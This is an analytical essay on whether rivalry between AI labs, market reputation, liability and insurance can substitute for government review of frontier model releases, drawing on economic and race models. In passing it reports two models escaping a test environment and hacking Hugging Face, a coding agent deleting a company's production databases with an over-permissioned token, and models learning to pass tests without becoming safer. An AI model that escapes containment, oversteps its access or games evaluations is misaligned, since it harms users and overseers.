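# Can competition between AI developers replace government regulation of frontier model releases?

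## The case for letting rival labs, rather than governments, check new models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, and several firms in China. A company releases a model when it makes it available to selected customers or to everyone. Before release, the company's own staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment.

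The developer usually decides when a model is ready. It tests the model, checks the results against its safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities require which protections) and issues a system card (a report on the tests, risks and safeguards). In July 2026, according to the broadcaster CNA, governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere were still weighing how to regulate frontier AI, while companies relied largely on voluntary commitments and their own testing.

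The usual case for regulation starts from the pressure on developers to release models quickly and cheaply. A developer under that pressure can drop, shorten or postpone a safety test or protection. If its model then helps someone break into a hospital's computers, much of the damage falls on people who neither made nor bought the model. Economists call such harm an externality, and a firm that does not pay for it has too little reason to prevent it.

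In the second half of 2026, Musk and David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued that competition between developers could provide much of the missing check on new models. Musk wants rival labs to inspect each other's models. Sacks thinks customers and the courts already give the leading labs enough reason to be careful. The two arguments rest on different facts and could fail for different reasons.

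### Musk's proposal

Musk set out his plan in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Before each release, competitors would get a week or two of early access to the new model and flag any danger they found. If the developer failed to deal with a serious concern, "that would be the moment for government to step in and take action". *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the system to start "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay. The plan included Chinese labs from the start, and Asianet Newsable reports that Musk proposed that reviewers send their warnings to both Washington and Beijing.

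Musk recorded the interview three days before publication, so he was not responding to OpenAI's disclosure that week that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He opposes putting officials in charge of the first judgement on a model, but he does not reject all public oversight. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that nine days earlier Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Musk endorses the proposal, according to the summary in CEOInterviews.AI's transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

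The first of his two premises is that rival labs have both the knowledge and the motive to find faults. The knowledge is plausible, since a team that has trained a frontier model has seen such models go wrong. On motive, he says that "competitors can keep each other honest". A lab gains when a competing product is late, so it should look hard for reasons to delay one. But it gains just as much from the delay if the fault isn't real, so it also has a motive to exaggerate the faults it finds.

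The other premise, as Musk told The Economist, is that someone in government who lacks deep technical understanding and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it quite difficult to know whether a model should be released. This could be false even if the first premise is true, because a government can hire people who have worked at the frontier. If it is true, it creates a problem for the proposal. Suppose Google warns that a new OpenAI model is dangerous and OpenAI replies that Google wants to protect its own sales. The dispute would go to officials who, in Musk's view, would struggle to judge it. They could instead act only when several labs object to the same model, but then a group of competitors could hold up a safe product by agreeing to object.

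Musk returned to the idea in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles, and explained how the checking would work. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), each developer would give its competitors access to a model it was about to release through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each competitor would run its own safety tests to see whether the model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, deceives, or behaves as a "malicious actor". A competitor that found an unrepaired fault would warn the public. Musk added that the prospect of civil or criminal claims would discourage developers from ignoring such a warning. The plan would therefore rely on legal liability as well as the government's last-resort intervention, because a plaintiff could use the public warning to show that the developer knew about the fault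 when it released the model.

Musk wants many sets of tests because he thinks nobody should grade their own homework. He compared the developer to an author who can no longer see the mistakes in a manuscript. Li Jia reports a more technical worry in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, alongside an abridged Chinese transcript of the talk. If a developer keeps adjusting a model against the same tests, the model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. This is harder to do with tests the developer did not write. Musk also suggested that labs publish their testing tools as open source, but that would weaken this protection, since a developer can train against a test once it is public.

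The obvious commercial objection is that a rival with early access could steal from the model by training its own system on the model's answers, a technique known as distillation. Musk replied that every request is logged, so copying should be easy to spot. That may be true of crude copying, which takes a great many requests. But logging does less to stop a competitor from learning, just by using the product for two weeks, what the model can do, where it is weak, and when to time a launch against it. Labs that are behind would get most of these benefits. Musk named Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders, so xAI would have more to learn from early access than they would.

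A reviewer with only API access can see how the model responds to requests, but little of how the developer trained it or what the model does inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and a review in the last two weeks before a release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

Musk claimed that the method would make finding problems far more likely, not that it was perfect. He told the audience that China would probably agree to it, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*. But xAI's competitors at home had not accepted the proposal by mid-September, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, which cites CNBC.

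No lab appears to have accepted it since. The companies have moved towards other kinds of outside check. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for third-party evaluators, which test a model but are not its developer, a competing developer or a government. He wanted them to have "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* counts Google and xAI among the companies that accept such evaluators. On 29 September Musk himself joined other technology executives in signing a voluntary accord at the White House.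 *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the opinion blog AI Central, lists an independent external auditor as the accord's outside check. So the labs seem willing, at least on paper, to be checked by outsiders that don't sell a competing model.

### Sacks's argument

Amodei and Altman had both said that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the rate at which models gain new capabilities. Sacks replied on 13 September, in a statement quoted by the conservative site Townhall (2026), that they should go ahead. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, whether measured by market share, revenue growth or capability, and that they themselves say their lead is widening. If their unreleased models frighten them, he argued, they can slow down without anyone's permission.

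Sacks then argued that labs have selfish reasons to make their models safe. A company whose product enables a seriously damaging cyberattack faces huge product-liability claims. Customers already punish companies whose models act unpredictably or without authorisation, and after the Hugging Face episode it was "simply good business" to give up some raw power for reliability. On this view a federal safety rule adds little, and Sacks called the demand for one a possible bid for regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. He also objected to letting the nonprofit evaluator METR police other companies, because he regards it as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

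The argument is weak because it needs two conditions that are in tension. The leaders can safely slow down only if no rival is close enough to overtake them, while customers can punish unreliable models only if they have another developer to switch to. Both conditions can be partly met with exactly two leading firms, since a customer can leave OpenAI for Anthropic, but then a firm that slows down could lose its lead to the other. Musk drew that conclusion in the same week, saying that the two companies' models are so similar that a pause by either could hand the advantage to the other. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) in July had said more generally that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that binds everyone at once and can verify that a slowdown is real.

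Sacks's solution is for the two firms to "agree not to build" superintelligence. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product is a core target of antitrust scrutiny, but in the same post he told the labs to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. Perhaps each firm could slow down separately and trust the other to follow. Even then, the plan would work only if the two firms really were a duopoly, and Axios had reported in August that the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download and modify, had reached frontier-level performance.

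Sacks also conceded, "I don't see what you see in the lab." His argument relies entirely on the company that built the model to discover a danger before release.

### Three things that "competitive pressure" can mean

Musk and Sacks are describing different mechanisms, and a third often comes up beside them.

In rival review, one developer tests a competitor's model before or after release. Market discipline, which is Sacks's subject, is the pressure that customers, investors, insurers and lawsuits put on a firm to make its product safe. The race to the top is the claim that when one firm adopts a safety practice, its rivals follow. Altman's promise to match Amodei on outside evaluators is a small example, though so far it is only a promise.

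Market discipline and the race to the top, if they work, can do so while each firm pursues its own interest and talks to none of the others, but rival review requires cooperation. A lab that cares only about its own profit has no reason to show an unfinished product to a competitor, who might learn from it or delay it with a false alarm. The competitor has better uses for its best testers than a model it will never sell. Both sides take part only if each expects the other to return the favour, and someone has to decide who gets access, for how long, and what counts as a serious fault. Rival review is therefore a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and enforces them on its own members.

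Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that they do not share unreleased models there, and xAI is not a member. Years of intense competition have not produced the exchange Musk has in mind, so strong competition is not evidence that rival labs will check each other's models.

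Two labs that each need the other's approval every few months may learn to go easy on each other. They could also exaggerate the dangers of each other's models if they expect to gain more from competing than from cooperating.

### What a substitute would have to do

Whether checks by rival labs can replace regulation depends on the kind of regulation. A government can intervene in a release in at least four ways, some much more forceful than others. It can require the developer to publish its test results or report them to an agency. It can test the model itself, which is partly why Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) exist. It can require a licence, so that the developer may not release the model until an authority approves. Or it can let developers release models by default but keep the power to block a particular one.

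In mid-2026, the US government had a weak form of testing and had used a power to block models at least once. An executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government oversight of unreleased models. OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 Sol could do before launching it, but said it did not expect this to become standard. The White House had also put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but had lifted them by 1 July, according to The Information's programme *Trump Lifts Claude Fable 5 Ban, Anthropic Preps Agent in Microsoft Teams* (2026).

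A disclosure rule is easier to replace than licensing or the power to block a release. A substitute for licensing or blocking has to detect the danger before the model is released, give the developer a reason to hold the model back, and stop a developer that refuses. The table shows what each mechanism offers, according to its supporters.

| Mechanism | Who detects the danger | Why the developer would hold back | Who stops a developer that refuses |
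|---|---|---|---|
| Rival review | Competitors, in a week or two of early access | Public alarm and the risk of lawsuits | Government, as a last resort |
| Market discipline | The developer before release; customers and victims afterwards | Lost customers, damages | Nobody before release; courts afterwards |
| Race to the top | The developer, with methods it copies from a more careful rival | It does not want to look worse than that rival | Nobody |

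The last column has the fewest entries, and all of them are public institutions. Judges enforce product liability law. In September, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called the private sector "the right place" to deal with worries about AI, but said that the administration would turn to law enforcement when necessary. Musk's plan requires more than that, because the government would have to step in when a lab ignores a warning. It would need the legal power to block the release and people who can judge within days whether the warning is sound. Unless Congress creates that power beforehand, the government can only ask the lab to hold the model back. Musk seems to allow for this. In September he said that more regulation might be needed over time, perhaps including a regulator set up by Congress, and that testing between rivals was the quickest thing to start with.

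## When markets reward safety without regulation

Sacks's claim that a reliable model is simply good business rests on an older argument in economics. Customers often cannot judge a product before they buy it, so the seller can save money by making it worse. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) and *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) examine what would stop such a seller if no court or regulator could punish it. Both papers argue that a firm will maintain quality if selling honestly earns enough from repeat customers that the firm fears losing them.

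### The reputation condition

Suppose a developer releases one model per period and customers cannot see how thoroughly it tested the model. Each release costs cH with proper testing and cL without, but earns p either way. If the developer cuts the tests, every customer finds out by the next period and none comes back.

A developer that always tests earns p − cH now and the same again in every later period. At an interest rate of r per period, those later profits are worth (p − cH)/r today. A developer that cuts the tests earns p − cL once and nothing afterwards. Testing therefore pays if

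(p − cH) + (p − cH)/r ≥ p − cL

Subtracting p − cH from both sides leaves

(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL

The left side is the future business the developer would lose, and the right side is what it would save by cutting the tests. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier version of Shapiro's article, gives the same condition as a minimum price: p ≥ cH + r(cH − cL). Customers have to pay more than the safe product costs to make, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". In their own model, a firm that cheats can also sell more units while its reputation lasts, but some price will usually still deter cheating. They calculate that at an interest rate of 5%, the exception would be a firm that could expand its output by more than 20 times.

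Suppose a release earns $500 million and costs $460 million with proper testing or $400 million without it. Cutting the tests saves $60 million, but a developer that tests properly still makes a $40 million profit. With r at 5%, its future profits are worth $40 million / 0.05, or $800 million, so it would be foolish to risk them for $60 million. A profit of just $3 million per release (5% of $60 million) would be enough to keep the developer testing properly. This strongly supports Sacks's position, because it shows that under the right conditions even a thin profit margin can protect customers.

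### When the condition fails

The example assumes that a shortcut is always discovered, but the untested model may turn out to have no fault, or it may have one that nobody notices. Shapiro allows for this by dividing r by the probability that buyers discover the true quality, and he mentions that buyers may find safety features hard to judge even after purchase. If customers discover only one shortcut in 20, the developer's expected loss falls from $800 million to $40 million, so it now gains by skipping the tests. To deter it, each release would have to make a profit of $60 million rather than $3 million.

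Delay has a similar effect. If several release cycles pass before anyone notices the fault, r rises roughly in proportion. It helps that many customers of AI companies pay by the month or by the request, so they can leave soon after they discover a problem. They will quickly notice a coding agent that breaks their software, but an ordinary customer has no occasion to find out whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

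Customers also need to know which firm to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. This could easily happen with AI if an attacker used models from several developers, or if the public came to distrust chatbots in general.

The developer must also expect to stay in business long enough to profit from its reputation. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no price can keep it honest, because it has nothing to lose in the last period. Customers expect it to cheat then, so it has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end weakens the incentive to stay honest but need not eliminate it. If the developer in the example sees a 20% chance that each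 release will be its last, its future profits are worth $128 million instead of $800 million. A lab that expects to go out of business if a rival launches first is in roughly this position. On the other hand, Klein and Leffler find that firms with growing demand need a smaller price premium, which should help an industry growing as fast as AI.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an attack that would cost outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, and the developer could prevent it for $60 million, so anyone counting all the costs would want the tests done.

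The developer still saves $60 million by skipping the tests and expects to lose $40 million in future business, so it skips them. The reputation condition does not include the harm to outsiders, so raising that harm from $500 million to $5 billion would not change the decision.

A disaster would quite likely frighten customers away even if none of them were hurt, but the developer can't lose more business than it has. If the attack drove away every customer, the developer would lose $800 million, less than 2% of the damage to everyone else.

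A legal minimum could change the developer's decision. Suppose the law requires tests costing $40 million and officials can check that the developer did them. Skipping the remaining tests would then save only $20 million, less than the $40 million the developer expects to lose by skipping them, so it does them voluntarily. Shapiro argues that minimum standards in general reduce what a firm can gain by exploiting its good name, so reputation can sustain quality at a lower price. The disadvantage is that some customers lose a cheaper product they would have preferred. Still, it is awkward for Sacks that a safety rule can strengthen market discipline in the standard model of reputation.

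### More competition can help or hurt

More competitors make it easier for customers to leave a careless developer, but they also push prices down, so the developer has less profit on each release to lose. Klein and Leffler show that a firm will always cheat at the perfectly competitive price, where honest firms earn nothing above their costs.

The table uses invented figures to show both effects. As before, skipping the tests saves $60 million, customers discover one shortcut in 20, and r is 5%.

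| Market | Profit per properly tested release | Customers who would leave | Expected loss from skipping the tests | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer | $200 million | 10% | $20 million | Skip |
| A few developers with distinct products | $100 million | 80% | $80 million | Test |
| Many developers with near-identical products | $20 million | 100% | $20 million | Skip |

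The market Sacks describes, with two leading labs that are both profitable and real alternatives to each other, would be close to the middle row. Cheap models of similar quality could push the market towards the bottom row. High fixed costs, such as the very large cost of training a frontier model, may have the opposite effect. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that they can lead to higher quality. Size may also help, since in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012), a firm with a monopoly on one product can sometimes make the quality of another credible at a lower price than competitive firms can. More competition therefore doesn't guarantee safer models.

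### Would lawsuits fill the gap?

A developer that was liable for the harm it caused would have a reason to care about people who are not its customers. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) compares liability with regulation on four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

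The answers are very different for an AI agent that destroys a customer's data and a model that helps someone kill thousands of people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an accident of the first kind happened in April 2026, when a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions and deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds.

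One reason to rely on liability in the data case is that the developer knows how its agent behaves and the customer knows what access it granted, while an official would know little about either. For a mass-casualty attack, the developer knows the model best, but a government may know more about pathogens and about who is trying to use them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) includes a case like this, in which the regulator knows something about the harm that the firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger then take too little care even if they expect to be sued, and a regulator can correct the mistake.

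The ability to pay separates the two cases more sharply. A large developer can compensate a customer for a lost database. It could not pay for a catastrophe. In Shavell's model a firm minimises

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where x is what it spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability that it faces a suit, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The last term means that the firm ignores any harm beyond what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that this can happen to companies as well as individuals. If the developer in the example has other assets of $10 billion, a $500 billion attack gives it no more reason to test than a $10 billion one.

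The developer could also escape a suit. A customer whose data disappears knows which agent deleted it, but victims of an attack might never learn which models the attacker used. Even if they did, they would have to show that the model's help mattered, and the developer would blame the criminal. In the example, a 1% chance of an attack that wipes out the developer's $10 billion in assets gives expected damages of $100 million if victims are certain to sue and win. Added to the $40 million in lost business, that is easily enough to make the developer run its $60 million of tests. But if victims would win less than one time in five, the expected loss falls below $60 million and the developer skips the tests.

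Administrative costs also favor leaving data losses to the courts and having officials examine frontier models before release. Courts deal only with the data losses that happen, whereas officials would have to inspect a vast number of products to prevent them all. Frontier releases are few, and examining each one costs little compared with the damage a catastrophe would cause.

By these four tests, liability works well for the data case but poorly for the mass-casualty case. Shavell takes a similar view of ordinary industries. He thinks activities with serious hazards to health or the environment "ought to be directly constrained in important ways".

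### What the courts have settled

American courts have not yet settled whether a developer would be liable for a cyberattack, as Sacks assumes. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases that accuse ChatGPT of causing psychological harm, including by encouraging suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists four unresolved questions in them:

- whether a chatbot is a product or a service
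- whether Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from suits over what other people post, also protects AI companies
- whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output
- whether the usual legal test for a defective design can apply to a language model

Even the best-known precedent, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is in doubt. The same article reports that the court treated a chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the judge let the claims proceed but left open whether a chatbot is a product, and that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

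The lawsuits that come closest to involving mass-casualty misuse followed the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of them. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If the argument about factual information succeeds, a developer whose model helped with a much larger attack would use it too.

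A cyberattack raises a further difficulty because many victims would lose money or data without being physically injured. Mondaq cites a December ruling in a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court held that New York law requires physical injury for a product-liability claim. Victims could try other kinds of claim, but Sacks's example may be one of the harder cases for the law he relies on.

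Recent cases suggest that liability can also reach software companies. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a June ruling in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The judge accepted that design features could cause harm regardless of content. Meta expects to win on appeal. People who never used the product are also suing. Reason's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces a complaint in which a woman says that OpenAI's automated system shut down her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that an employee restored it the next day. These are allegations, but if such claims succeed in court, non-customers would have some of the power that the reputation model gives only to customers.

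### Whether insurers will do the checking

Insurers can press a company to take precautions before anything goes wrong by charging more or refusing cover if it doesn't. AI Central's *The coverage gap* suggests that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. But they would have to accept the risk, and many are trying to avoid it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, one form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims, and another deals with product liability. Childress (2026), writing for policyholders in *“A-Eye” On Coverage*, thinks many existing policies still cover AI losses. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t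 covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI rather than the labs that build it, so any pressure on the labs is indirect. A hospital without insurance might insist on a more reliable model, or on a promise that the developer will pay for the model's mistakes. It might also carry the risk without noticing. Cyber insurers, by contrast, have begun to offer explicit cover for AI, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Such policies also tend to be written for intrusions, so they may not pay for even a simple data loss like the one at PocketOS, where the agent used valid credentials.

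The largest risks are the least attractive to insurers. AI Central cites a specialist at the broker Aon who thinks the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. Insurers can spread the cost of independent accidents across many customers, but such a fault would affect all of them at once.

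By 2002, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required each American nuclear reactor operator to carry $200 million of primary liability insurance (Cato Institute, 2002). The law guarantees victims some compensation, but it also gives the industry indemnity protection, which the Cato Institute criticises as a subsidy. A similar insurance requirement for AI might make insurers examine frontier models more closely, but it would also be a form of regulation.

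### The best reply for liability

A defender of liability can accept all these gaps and still argue that regulators would do worse. Regulators have to write rules before they understand a new technology, and a uniform rule will be too strict for some models and too lax for others. In Shavell's formal model, a regulator who can't observe each firm's risk sets the standard for the average firm. Liability adjusts automatically, because a developer that finds an unexpected danger has to worry about it at once, even if no official has thought of it.

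Lawsuits can also affect safety work long before a verdict. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable, claiming among other things that the company had suppressed internal warnings. In response, National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) advised AI companies to keep thorough records of their safety reviews and risk assessments. A developer that follows this advice creates the documents a future plaintiff would ask for, so warnings from its own staff become harder to ignore. A suit by a state can also help when no single victim has the money or evidence to sue.

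This is a good argument for keeping liability and not letting regulatory approval replace it, which is one of Sacks's complaints. But it assumes that the developer recognises the danger. If a lab believes that the chance of an attack is one in a million, the threat of damages will hardly affect its decision, and a court can correct the mistake only after people have died.

Shavell's model also gives little support for relying on only liability or only regulation. Liability alone is best only when firms are certain to be sued and can pay in full. When neither the chance of a suit nor the firm's assets are too small, the best policy combines liability with a safety standard, which can be lower than it would be without liability. When either is very small, liability adds nothing, and the policy has to rely on the standard alone. A developer that destroys a customer's data may be close to the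 first case, while a model that could help with a mass-casualty attack is closer to the last.

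## Mathematical models of safety in a development race

The reputation condition describes one developer deciding whether cheating its customers would be profitable. It leaves out rivals that could launch first while the developer is still testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of this problem that several later models of AI races extend or dispute.

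### The Armstrong model

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and µ, that measures how good it is at building AI. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.

Once a team has won, only its safety level, s, matters. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and its AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity would mostly be the profit a lab expects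 to lose by coming second.

The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds at most 1 to its score. If µ is 10, the gaps between teams are usually too large to close that way, so few teams will try. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins, so they all skip every precaution.

### How much safety a leader can afford

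Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D, and both know it. The leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. Safety can't exceed 1, so the most the leader can afford is min(1, D/e). It will choose exactly that much, because a safer win is worth more to it.

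With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times out of four. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.5, losing would be worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 to the follower. The follower could get almost 0.3 by choosing a safety level just under 0.3 and overtaking, so the leader would lose the race.

Halving the lead to 0.1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.125, which raises the chance of disaster to 87.5%. If enmity also halves, to 0.4, safety returns to 0.25, because safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. With the original lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5.

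A rule that forced both teams to take full precautions would not change who wins. In the first example, it would raise the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2. So a lab may ask for binding rules because it wants precautions that would put it at a disadvantage if it took them alone, rather than to hurt its competitors, as Sacks suspects.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

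Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability, and the gap between the top two capabilities determines the winner's safety, as in the example above. The table applies their formulas to four races.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows all |
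|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

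The paper's formulas only partly support its best-known result, summarised in the abstract, that more knowledge brings more danger. Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting precautions would win the race or only make its own victory more dangerous, while two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut would decide it. But the last row shows that knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. A team that knows only that it is fairly weak cuts its precautions in case a rival is stronger, while a team that can see it has a comfortable lead doesn't need to.

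### What rival review would reveal

Musk's plan would show each lab how capable its competitors' next models are. The Armstrong model gives a reason to worry about sharing this information if the labs are close in capability and losing the race would be very bad for them. A reviewer that learns it is only slightly behind might shorten the tests on its own next model, and the developer under review might expect this and shorten its tests too.

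The danger is probably small if review takes place a week or two before release, because everyone will soon be able to measure the model anyway. It would be larger if labs inspected each other's models during training or internal deployment, because that would reveal much more about who is ahead.

The Armstrong result also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They model two states competing over a military technology, but the argument could apply to companies. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first competitor wins with probability

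exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss, and as m grows the higher score wins almost every time. Greater decisiveness usually means greater danger, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of victory.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, revealing capabilities becomes more dangerous than keeping them private at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.2 in score wins 77% of the time. If a slightly better AI model usually leaves its rivals with plenty of customers, the real race may be below that point, and revealing capabilities could make it safer.

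They illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information would have reduced the pressure to race. The launch of Sputnik increased that pressure by showing the Americans that the Soviets had made more progress than they had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme. The examples make the mechanism plausible, but they were not chosen to test it.

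Revealing how careful a lab is could have a different effect from revealing how capable it is. In a single race it doesn't help, because a follower that sees the leader taking too many precautions knows it can overtake. But labs release new models repeatedly. Suppose two equally capable labs have an enmity of 0.8, so that winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.2. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If one secretly takes slightly fewer precautions, it is certain to win and gets almost 1. Both labs have this incentive, and with no lead, neither can take any precautions without risking being overtaken, so both end up with nothing.

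If the labs can see each other's precautions, each can threaten to drop its own in all later races if the other cheats by dropping them first. Cheating gains a lab 0.4 now but loses it 0.6 in every later race, so both labs stay careful as long as each race matters to them at least 40% as much as the one before. If they can't see each other's precautions, the loser can't tell whether its rival cheated or was lucky, so the threat is much weaker. The threat also fails if a lab believes the next model will decide the competition permanently.

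In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five conditions that make this kind of cooperation easier, and four of them correspond to numbers in the example:

- shared upside: both labs do well if both are careful (0.6 each)
- shared downside: both do badly if neither is (0 each)
- low advantage: a lab gains little by cheating a careful rival (here 0.4)
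- low exposure: the careful lab loses little when its rival cheats (here its payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.2)

The remaining condition is high trust, meaning that each lab expects the other to cooperate. Evidence of a lab's safety effort can build some of that trust. A third-party evaluator could provide this evidence without telling competitors how capable the lab's model is. If a competitor reviewed the model instead, it couldn't easily avoid learning this, because testing a model for dangerous abilities reveals what it can do.

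### When rivals slow each other down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers some support for Sacks and Musk. It models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk grows or stays the same as the more advanced firm moves further past the limit.

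If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. If the risk is high enough, mutual restraint is the only one. A firm that is behind still hurries to catch up, but the leader stops a certain distance beyond the safety limit and waits until safety knowledge advances or its rival catches up. Self-interest can therefore lead a firm to pause even when no law requires it.

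But the risk may have to be very high. In the model, two firms that start level with the safety limit earn more by racing forever than by staying at the limit unless the effective hazard from racing is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

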